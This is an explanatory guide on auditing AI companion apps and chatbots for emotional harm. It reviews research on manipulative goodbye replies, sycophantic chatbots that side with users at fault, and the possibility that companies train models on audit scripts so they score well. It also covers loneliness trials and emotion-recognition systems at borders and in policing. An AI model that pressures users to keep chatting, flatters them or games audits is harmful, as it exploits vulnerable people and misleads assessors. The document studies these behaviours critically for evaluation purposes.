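Suppose coders judge 74 of an app's 200 replies manipulative, a rate of 37%. The standard error, which measures how much such a rate varies by chance, is √(0.37 × 0.63 ÷ 200), or about 3.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 30% to 44%.

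This formula assumes that the replies are independent, but 20 replies from each of ten characters aren't, because a clingy character tends to be clingy every time. With a correlation of 0.2 between replies from the same character, the 200 replies contain about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 22–52%. Collecting a few replies from each of many characters is much better.

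A count of zero should also be reported with a confidence interval. Dividing 3 by the number of replies gives an approximate upper limit, so Flourish's true rate under those test conditions could be as high as 1.5%. On an app that handles a million goodbyes a day, that rate would mean 15,000 manipulative replies a day.

Comparisons need larger samples than most people expect. If the rate falls from 37% to 28% after an update, with 200 replies from each version, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 0 to 18 points, so the improvement may be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 37% to 30%, the assessor needs about 700 replies from each version. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between lonely and settled profiles.

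The audit also needs a control conversation in which the user makes an ordinary remark in place of the goodbye, because some chatbots end nearly every message with a question. If an app asks as many questions after "I had soup for lunch" as after "I'm off to bed", it tends to prolong conversations in general, which may be a fault but is not a response to the user leaving.

Where users can choose a character, a second control separates the character's effect from that of the underlying model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy, tested 13 models as plain assistants and then again in 275 roles. The plain-assistant test gives each model's baseline rate of sycophancy, and the change from that baseline shows the role's effect.

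### Coding the replies

Coders need written definitions with borderline examples, and they should not know which app, version or profile produced a reply. At least two people should code each reply independently so that the assessor can measure how far they agree.

Raw agreement can flatter the coders. Suppose each of two coders marks 37% of 200 replies as manipulative, and they agree on 90% of the replies. Some of that agreement would happen if both were guessing. By chance alone they would both say "manipulative" 0.37 × 0.37 = 13.7% of the time and both say "fine" 0.63 × 0.63 = 39.7% of the time, which makes 53.4%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the coders covered:

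kappa = (0.90 − 0.534) ÷ (1 − 0.534) ≈ 0.79

When manipulative replies are rare, 90% agreement between two coders can be worthless, even though it is good by most conventions. If each coder marks only 5% of the replies as manipulative and they agree on 90% overall, they never marked the same reply. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then slightly below zero.

Disagreements between coders also affect the reported rate. In the first example, both coders marked 64 replies and each marked another 10 alone. Counting only the replies that both marked gives 32%, while counting those that either marked gives 42%. De Freitas and colleagues analysed only the replies on which their coders agreed. This made little difference because agreement was at least 0.91 for every app, on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, the coders were two of the researchers and had devised the categories themselves,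 so outsiders might agree less.

Two coders can also agree perfectly and both be wrong, most likely because they mistake warmth for pressure. They can separate the two by coding warmth on its own, then asking whether the reply accepts the user's goodbye and whether it makes the user responsible for the companion's feelings. Some recent benchmarks address the same confusion. *FIGS* (2026), for example, is designed to test for sycophancy over several turns of conversation without penalising empathy.

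Language models can code thousands of replies cheaply, but their coding needs checking. Asif, Rosales Laguan and Khan (2025), in *DarkPatterns-LLM*, tested how well models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 detected manipulative text. Scores ranged from 65% to 90%, and the models were consistently weak at spotting patterns that undermine people's autonomy, which matter most when a user says goodbye. Newer models may well do better. An assessor can check a model's accuracy by having people code a few hundred of the same replies, chosen at random.

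### Testing for sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder for users to notice than a plea to stay, because it feels like good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, took the writer's side in 51% of these cases on average. The Reddit verdicts reflect the norms of one community, but the result was similar when the models were compared with other human judgements.

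Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be either sycophantic or critical.

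People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot about their own conflict rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the critical condition. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. A cooler, more machine-like tone did not change that effect either.

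The experiments compare endorsement with criticism and have no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues explain that people tended to take "neutral" replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to create.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four newer models: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. The study used the ELEPHANT benchmark, which draws on the same Reddit forum. In one part of it, the model judges a conflict as one person tells it and then, in a separate chat, as the other person tells it. If the model clears both people, its judgements are contradictory and sycophantic, and researchers can establish this without deciding who was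 really at fault.

Klem and Peters ran the tests through both the consumer websites and the companies' developer interfaces. The websites were generally more sycophantic. The largest gap was an odds ratio of 7.56. At that ratio, a 50% rate through the developer interface would correspond to 88% on the website. The pattern reversed for DeepSeek on the two-sided test, where it cleared both parties in 43% of conflicts on its website and 82.3% through the developer interface.

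An assessor therefore has to test the version that customers use, which most researchers don't do. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on developer interfaces. De Freitas and colleagues also used such interfaces in the farewell study, to automate their conversations with Chai and Flourish, the two apps with the lowest rates. Flourish's focus on wellbeing may fully explain its clean result, but repeating the test in the app itself would give more convincing evidence.

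### Using ready-made benchmarks

An assessor can save time by starting from an existing set of test prompts, such as *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which tests chatbots for six deceptive patterns, including attempts to retain the user and favouritism towards the developer's own products. The paper reports manipulative behaviour in models from several leading companies. Those models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now obsolete, so the scores do not apply to current products, but the list of patterns is still useful.

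Old tests can make new models look better than they are. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of prompting methods, some older sycophancy tests produced rates of zero in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompt. The researchers took this to mean that the tests had become too easy. When they gave one of the same models, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten prompts from ELEPHANT, it accepted the user's slanted framing of a conflict in half of them under standard prompting. Ten prompts are too few to estimate a rate, but enough to show that the zeros on the older tests did not rule out sycophancy.

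Benchmarks can also give conflicting results because they measure different things under the same name. Klem and Peters note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which mainly tests agreement about facts, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. A company that cites one good score should explain why that benchmark suits its product. For a companion app, flattery about personal conflicts matters more than agreement about facts.

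Testing a model only with prompts also misses everything outside the chat window. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined five popular companion apps. The researchers recorded themselves using the apps, annotated the interfaces, and found substantial use of deceptive patterns, along with game-like features. The paid reconciliations and notifications expressing jealousy described in Chen and Hiniker's interviews would likewise show up only in a test of the whole product.

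### How an audit can still mislead

Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that can change a system's replies. De Freitas and colleagues told GPT-4o to ask follow-up questions and encourage detailed answers, so the AI companions were responding to an unusually attentive user. A tired person who types "k bye" may get a different response. Assessors can reduce this difference by using goodbyes from people who have agreed to share their logs and by having human testers repeat a sample of the conversations.

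The conversations in the audit were also very short. A manipulative reply after four exchanges is good evidence of how an app treats new users, but it doesn't show how the app treats someone who has confided in it for a year. Fresh accounts make replies comparable, but they remove the companion's memory, which several of Chen and Hiniker's participants said had drawn them in. One woman became fond of her companion as the app learned about her, and later had second thoughts about deleting it after a farewell conversation. Memory could raise or lower the rate of manipulative replies, since an app might plead more with an attached user, or less if pleading isn't needed to keep them. The assessor should therefore also test a smaller set of accounts that have been kept going for several weeks with a consistent life story.

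On platforms where users write the characters, a test's result can depend on which characters the assessor chooses. The farewell study sampled at random from the popular ones on display. If a few characters attract most of the conversation, weighting each character by the time people spend with it would give a better estimate of what users experience. The assessor should also record who wrote each character and what instructions it contains, because a company can fix faults in its own model but has to moderate those in a user's character.

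When an audit is repeated after an update, a change in the rate may not be caused by the app if the language model that plays the user has changed as well. The assessor should therefore save the user's messages and reuse them where the conversation allows. A company may also have trained its model on scripts it has seen, so the assessor should add new ones each time. Coders' standards can drift too, and the simplest protection is to shuffle replies from the old version in with the new ones and have the same people code them all.

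## Measuring the effects on users

Assessors can use an audit to establish that an app sends pleading messages, but they need data on its users to find out whether those users become lonelier and whether the app is the cause. Some of the most widely quoted studies use designs that cannot separate cause from effect.

### What each kind of study can show

Lonely people may seek out chatbots, so a survey can find more loneliness among users even if the product does nothing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 30% of them use a companion app, as do 10% of the other 800. Then 60 of the app's 140 users (43%) are lonely, compared with 140 of the 860 non-users (16%). If the app helps a quarter of its lonely users stop being lonely, the share among users falls to 32%. That is still about twice the share among non-users, so a survey would make a helpful app look harmful.

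The Gallup survey that Gault reported found a link between AI friendship and loneliness, but that link doesn't show whether one caused the other. Surveying the same people again months later can show which came first, but something else, such as a breakup, may have caused both. Linking surveys to chat logs helps because people describe their own use inaccurately, but it doesn't establish cause either.

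A randomised trial assigns people to versions of a product at random, so lonely people should be spread evenly across the groups. This protects only the comparison between those groups. If participants then choose how long to use the product, comparing heavy users with light users is no better than a survey.

Most trials last only a few weeks and rely on paid volunteers. A platform experiment, an A/B test on real customers, avoids this artificial setting and can cover hundreds of thousands of people. However, the company usually measures what users do rather than how they feel, and users may not know they are taking part.

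Case reports include clinicians' accounts, forum posts and the chat logs in lawsuits over users' deaths. They can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes analyses of Replika forums in which users reported harassment, encouragement of self-harm and signs of emotional dependence. Such reports cannot show how common these harms are, because nobody knows how many similar users had no trouble. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some will have a breakdown during a period of heavy use whatever the chatbot does. A full chat log is more informative than a recollection, especially if it shows the person's plans changing in response to specific replies.

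### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether their friends' emotions would affect what they wrote. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in the scientific journal PNAS. Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two had worked on the study at Cornell University.

Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. One group of users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. The posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages. Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. The experiment needed separate controls because positive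 words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in only 22.4%, so hiding positive posts removed much more of the feed.

About 155,000 people in each condition posted at least once that week. The table shows how the share of emotional words in their own posts changed compared with the controls, in percentage points and in standard deviations (*d*).

| Change to the feed | Positive words written | Negative words written |
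|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | −0.10 (*d* = 0.02) | +0.04 (*d* = 0.001) |
| Fewer negative posts | +0.06 (*d* = 0.008) | −0.07 (*d* = 0.02) |

These effects are tiny. A fall of 0.10 percentage points is one fewer positive word per thousand. At *d* = 0.02, a randomly chosen person who saw fewer positive posts would have written a smaller share of positive words than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The differences were statistically significant only because the sample was so large.

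Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale. They estimated that even an effect size of *d* = 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. The arithmetic is reasonable, but many trivial changes are not equivalent to one serious harm, and an average effect doesn't show whether a few people reacted strongly.

Word counts are also a poor measure of mood. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The experiment is therefore good causal evidence about what people wrote, but much weaker evidence about what they felt. In the later experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants directly about their anger.

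People also wrote less when their feeds contained fewer emotional posts, a result with more obvious commercial value. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words in total, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. A company that wanted users to post more therefore had a reason to leave emotional posts in the feed.

### The dispute over consent

The paper caused an outcry within days. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had reviewed the study's ethics.

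Kramer and colleagues had written that all users gave informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out that the policy in force at the time did not mention research, testing or analysis. Facebook changed the policy in May 2012, four months after the experiment. EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the study was a deceptive trade practice, and the British and Irish data protection regulators also made inquiries, according to the Los Angeles Times (2014).

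Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its rules because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. A university spokesperson told the Cornell Daily Sun (2014) that Guillory and Hancock had only joined early discussions and analysed the results. The paper credits both with helping to design the research, which suggests that they did more than the spokesperson described.

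PNAS did not retract the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, its editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules on human research. Verma was still concerned that Facebook's methods might not have respected informed consent or given people a chance to opt out.

Michael Luca of Harvard Business School defended the study in Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users, Faces Blowback*. He said a university board would probably have approved it, because research doesn't need informed consent if it influences people subtly, tells them no outright lies and causes only minor harm. The tiny effects support his view that the harm was minor. But Facebook could not have known the size of the effects beforehand, and an independent reviewer might at least have asked for a way to opt out.

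The episode still affects what researchers can learn. OpenAI's researchers later argued that users should be told about experiments on their emotional well-being and should opt in. This is partly why, in 2025, they combined a passive analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use with a separate trial with volunteers.

### What OpenAI saw on its own platform

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. A language model answered yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the user was seeking support or the chatbot had used a pet name. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak to ChatGPT. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who were among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

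Emotional use was rare and varied widely between users. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users showed a typical sign of emotional use in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The signs appeared regularly among the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

The researchers also followed power users for up to three months. Most changed little, but small groups became either more emotional or less emotional in their use. The logs don't show what caused these changes. A user whose conversations became more affectionate may have been responding to the chatbot or to an event in their own life, such as a divorce.

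A survey of 4,076 users gave some support to the automated labels. Those who called ChatGPT a friend tended to have more conversations labelled as showing affection or seeking support. But the survey can't be used to estimate reliably how many people regard ChatGPT as a friend. Users chose whether to answer, and it appeared as a pop-up on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

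### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI ran the trial with the MIT Media Lab, recruiting 2,539 people and asking them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 completed it, and each received $100. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the main report.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, made up of three versions of the chatbot and three kinds of daily task.

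| | Options |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | Text only; a neutral, professional voice; a more engaging voice |
| Daily task | A personal topic, such as a treasured memory; a practical topic, such as budgeting; no set topic |

The study used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which covers compulsive or unhealthy habits.

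In their revised analysis, Fang and colleagues found that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes after four weeks, even though the conditions differed in practice. For example, personal topics led to more emotional conversations, and the engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one.

The summary by Phang and colleagues can give a different impression. They reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users "when controlling for usage duration". But participants chose how long to talk after they had been assigned a chatbot, so controlling for duration can mislead. Suppose moderately lonely people talk to the voice version for an hour because it is engaging, while only very lonely people talk to the text version for that long. Among people who talked for an hour, voice users would then be less lonely than text users even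 if voice had no effect on loneliness. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem.

Heavier use was associated with worse results in every condition. The heaviest ChatGPT users socialised less and became more emotionally dependent. Among the top tenth by usage, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. This link between use and outcomes is a useful warning sign, but it is a correlation, even though the data come from a randomised trial. People who were already struggling may have talked for longer.

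On average, participants were less lonely and less sociable at the end of the month than at the start. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every participant used it. A group without a chatbot might have changed in the same way because the season changed or the novelty of the study wore off.

The null result has limits too. About 327 people used each version of the chatbot, so a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a smaller one. More than 60% of the recruits did not finish, and they may have differed from those who did. The trial is good evidence against large average effects from a month of light use, but it is weak evidence that talking to a romantic companion for three hours a night is harmless.

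### Confiding in a companion

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026, comes closer to studying heavy companion use. The researchers surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom donated chat histories containing 464,687 messages. The survey measured well-being with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging.

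The number of companion users depended heavily on how they were counted. Only 11.8% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words like "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship, and 92.9% of those who donated chats had at least one companionship conversation. A company that counts only users who say they came for companionship will miss most of the people who use its product that way.

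People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being by all three measures. For self-declared companion users, the difference was −0.48 on the study's scale (95% interval −0.70 to −0.25). More intensive chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being in the survey data, so the companionship result does not support a general warning about time spent with chatbots.

The link between companionship and well-being varied with how much people confided (a statistical interaction). For someone who confided an average amount, the estimated difference in well-being between companion users and others was −0.28. The difference fell by 0.38 with each additional standard deviation of disclosure, so it was about −0.66 at one standard deviation above average and about +0.10, or close to zero, at one below.

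The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence for the overall link. The pattern appeared when the researchers defined companion users by their stated main purpose, which identified only about 133 people. When they used the relationship descriptions instead, which identified several times as many, the estimate shrank to −0.11 and was no longer statistically significant.

The chat logs also make reverse causation very plausible. The most revealing conversations often concerned emotional distress (60.8%), suicidal thoughts (18.0%) or substance use (17.5%). People with these problems would have lower well-being than others even without the app. Zhang and colleagues suggest that relying on a chatbot may displace other people, or that unhappy people may turn to chatbots and tell them more.

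The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than the data. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but the study did not find that this use had a worse association with well-being for them than for anyone else (the interaction was 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero). The study also found no sign that companions made up for a lack of friends, which is a fair point against the industry's usual claim.

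The result gives assessors a reason to look first at users who confide a great deal. The product may be harming these users, or they may have been in trouble before they started using it. In either case, a company should not train its chatbot to keep them talking.

### Evidence that companions help

Experiments show that companions can relieve loneliness in the short term. *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), a summary from the maker of a consumer app, describes experiments in which a short session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. De Freitas, whose audit exposed manipulative goodbyes, ran the best known of these with other colleagues, producing some of the best evidence that these products help. Their participants also became less lonely over a week of daily chats, largely because the companion made them feel heard.

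The benefit is harder to find over longer periods. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia, with nearly 300 first-semester students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some talked to a chatbot designed to be a supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became measurably less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, though there was no sign it did worse.

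Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found a similar null result in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the two groups' social lives did not differ significantly overall.

These results do not rule out immediate relief, since a conversation may make an evening more bearable without changing how lonely the person feels two weeks later. Texting a fellow student can also lead to meeting them, whereas a chatbot cannot introduce users to a friend unless its designers build it to try.

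Over a year, the association turns negative. Moen cites a study of more than 2,000 adults in which more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people went on to use chatbots more. If both findings are right, some users could be in a cycle where loneliness and chatbot use increase each other. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Both studies followed people over time, which makes their evidence stronger than that of a single survey, but neither rules out a common cause.

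### What happens when people stop

The best causal evidence on loneliness comes from an experiment in which people stopped using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Because everyone had agreed to give up AI for some time, the two groups are more comparable than people who chose to quit and people who didn't would be.

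The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, with an estimated difference of −0.10 (*p* = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness persisted, at −0.16, two weeks after they were free to use AI again.

Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants. In their written answers, they described asking other people for help with things they would normally have given to AI. A student who asks a classmate instead of ChatGPT to explain an equation may get a conversation along with the answer. If this explanation is right, an assistant can reduce contact between people without appealing to their emotions.

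The size of the effect is uncertain, because a *p*-value of 0.03 implies a 95% interval running from almost zero to about twice the estimate. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have treated two weeks without AI as a self-improvement project. The experiment is better evidence of cause than any survey of companion users, but applying its numbers to those users would be a mistake. An isolated person who loses an AI companion may have nobody to turn to, whereas someone who loses a spreadsheet helper may ask a colleague.

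Companies usually need to know only whether a less clingy version of their product would be better for its users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) developed a suitable method for their randomised trials. They used steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to turn a trait up or down, to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. The trait included simulated emotion, humour, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. Testing several intensities lets researchers see whether the effects grow as the trait gets stronger. A company that sells AI companions could do the same with consenting customers over several months, and survey those who leave as well as those who stay.

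### Attachment, dependence or addiction

Researchers disagree about what to call heavy involvement with a chatbot, and the term they choose affects how many people they count. In *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of chatbots and robots. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the team concluded the studies do not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

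Attachment and addiction both have strict definitions. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. Distress when a company withdraws a companion would meet one of these conditions. Addiction requires something like losing control of the habit, letting it displace other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. Turning to a chatbot for reassurance every night does not by itself meet any of these criteria for addiction.

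The studies mostly did not measure whether users had lost control of their chatbot use. In one survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot. This suggests that they valued it, but not that they had lost control of their use.

The records of the review's original search had not survived, so the team rechecked the included studies and does not claim to have found every relevant one. Although the 12 studies haven't shown addiction, it may still occur. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, covered more of the literature and found that only six of 22 empirical records provided even moderately strong evidence. Yan worked alone and also lacked full search records, but the two reviews reached similar conclusions.

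Other researchers do use the language of addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of "problematic AI use", includes one paper that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment together with difficulty stopping. Another describes a feeling of "incompleteness" when the system is unavailable, though people could feel the same way after leaving their phone at home. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a useful concept.

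The sceptics have the better case on the diagnosis, but an assessor doesn't need a diagnosis, because a product can exploit people who would never meet the criteria for a disorder. It is more useful to ask users whether they have tried and failed to cut down, lost sleep, or started seeing fewer people. These questions come closer to measuring emotional dependence, here meaning reliance that is hard to reduce and crowds out other support.

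### How a small percentage becomes a large number

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of emotional reliance or crisis in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% of them was about 800,000 people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number at 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
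| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows may overlap, so their totals should not be added together. The figures are also weekly. Over a year, the number of people affected in the last row must be between 1.2 million, if the same people appear every week, and about 62 million, if they are entirely new each week. The company would need to track individual users over time to find the actual number.

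As with the distress detector described earlier, even a low error rate matters a lot when the condition is this rare. If the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand unaffected users, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms a week, two thirds of the 1.2 million. It could also miss people who never put their distress into words. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures substantially.

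Changing the definition can make an even bigger difference. The scoping review of mental health harms cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which a questionnaire found light to moderate dependence in 76%. That is about 500 times OpenAI's figure for emotional attachment. A critic could accurately quote the first figure and a company the second. They hardly conflict, because the survey's figure covers mild dependence among its participants, while OpenAI's covers strong signs of attachment in a week of conversations.

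These percentages can be used to estimate how many people a bad reply could reach. If an update made replies worse in only 1% of the conversations with the 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning, it could affect 12,000 people in a week. The percentages are not evidence that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many people in crisis would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have found the chatbot helpful.

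### The evidence for each harm

| Possible harm | Best evidence | Is it causal? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in a chat after saying goodbye | Farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues | Yes, for a minute or so of extra chat with a new companion |
| More anger from a social media feed | Reranking experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues | Yes, but the effect had faded by the later survey |
| Less willingness to repair a relationship after a conflict | Sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues | Yes, compared with a critical chatbot |
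| Less time with other people | Deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues | Yes, for general assistants over two weeks |
| More loneliness | The same experiment; for companions, the year-long study cited by Moen | Yes for assistants, though small and uncertain; not established for companions |
| Lower well-being among users who confide in companions | Survey and chat logs from Zhang and colleagues | No: unhappy users may confide more |
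| Emotional dependence and problematic use | Heaviest users in the trial by Fang and colleagues | No: participants chose how long to talk |
| A distinct addiction to chatbots | The 12-study review reported by Dolan | Not established as a disorder |
| Psychosis, mania or suicidal crisis | Case reports, and OpenAI's weekly estimates | Not established by either: case reports give no rate, and the estimates give no cause |

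## Assessing emotion recognition by governments, employers and schools

When an institution with power over people tries to read their emotions, refusing has consequences, so their agreement is poor evidence that they accept the system. While someone who dislikes a companion app can delete it, a pupil can't walk out of a lesson because a camera is scoring their attention, and a traveller who refuses an interview may not get across the border.

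Errors also cost more. A suspect whom police software wrongly judges to be lying may face hours of extra questioning and never learn why.

People also behave differently when they are monitored by someone with power over them. Employees who know their manager will see their mood score have a reason to look cheerful, and doing so raises the score whether or not they feel better. More accurate software does not solve this, because it will detect a well-acted smile as reliably as a real one.

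Many of the best-known cases are trials or vendors' descriptions of their own products. An assessor who hears that a government uses emotion recognition should find out whether the system ever ran, on whom, and whether anyone acted on its output.

### A lie detector at the EU's borders

iBorderCtrl was a research project, with €4.5 million of EU funding, that aimed to speed up checks at land borders. One part of it was a lie detector. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes how it worked. Travellers logged on before their journey and answered questions from an animated border guard while a webcam recorded their faces. Software looked for tiny movements that supposedly reveal lying, and a human guard later saw a score out of 100.

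*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) examines in detail the 32-person experiment that provided the evidence for the detector. Some participants told the truth, while others took on a false identity and packed a suitcase with a forbidden item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. The developers cut the interviews into one-second clips, measured 38 features such as blinking and head movement, and trained a neural network on 86,586 examples.

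That number is misleading because all the examples came from the same 32 people, and clips of the same person resemble each other. When the same people appeared in the training and test data, the network was about 95% accurate. On nine pairs of people who were not in the training data, it averaged 76% for truth-tellers and 74% for liars, and its accuracy for individuals ranged from 10% to 100%. Every traveller at a border is new to the system, so only the second set of figures is relevant.

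Even at those accuracy rates, most alarms would be false if few travellers lied, as with the distress detector. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculated that if 5% of travellers lied, 86% of the people flagged would be honest. About a quarter of all travellers would have to lie before half of the flags were right.

The project ran pilots with border officers in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Travellers took part voluntarily, and Biometric Update reported beforehand that guards would not turn anyone away because of the system's result. The Intercept's reporter tried it at the Serbian–Hungarian border and answered all 16 questions honestly. The system classified four answers as false and gave her a score of 48. The guard told her that the system recommended further checks, but nobody carried them out. She saw her result only after making a formal request for her data.

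One mistake doesn't establish an error rate, but the case shows that a traveller could fail the test without finding out. The project argued on its website that discrimination could not occur because the test was voluntary. That argument would no longer apply once a border authority made the test compulsory, and only a compulsory test would catch many liars.

The pilots ended in August 2019. The official closing report, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, calls the results "promising" but gives no accuracy figures. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, requested the project's documents in 2018 and received one in full and part of another. ARTICLE 19's *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition* reports that the EU's highest court later upheld a ruling that put the companies' commercial interests above public access. The court did say that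 a project's results are not automatically trade secrets.

No border authority in the EU appears to have adopted the detector. According to Techdirt (2023), the project conceded in its own FAQ that it posed risks to fundamental rights. In *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders*, Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) reported that authorities were testing emotion detectors at EU borders, while face recognition gates were already in use. A public body that pays for such a trial can avoid the secrecy by requiring in the contract that the error rates be published.

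### Police use in China

For China, it is harder to separate what police use from what companies advertise. *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a report by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, identified ten companies offering emotion recognition for public security. The table shows how strong the evidence is for some of their claims.

| Company | Reported use or result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Hawkeye | Helped catch 153 "criminals" at Yiwu railway station in a year | A local news story |
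| Miaodong | Interrogation software improved from 50% to 80% accuracy after police shared old recordings | The company's own figure |
| EmoKit | Police in Qujing would try its interrogation software | The chief executive's description of a pilot |
| Xinktech | Pilot with police in Wuhan, and sales to police and prosecutors in seven regions | Reports of a demonstration visit and of sales |
| Taigusys | Warns prison staff about inmates with "abnormal emotions" | Marketing at a police equipment fair |

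None of these claims includes the number of innocent people the software flagged. The Yiwu figure is particularly weak because the news story's headline was about people carrying two identity cards, an offence that an ordinary document check could reveal. ARTICLE 19 also found it unclear whether several of Alpha Hawkeye's station and airport pilots used emotion recognition or only face recognition.

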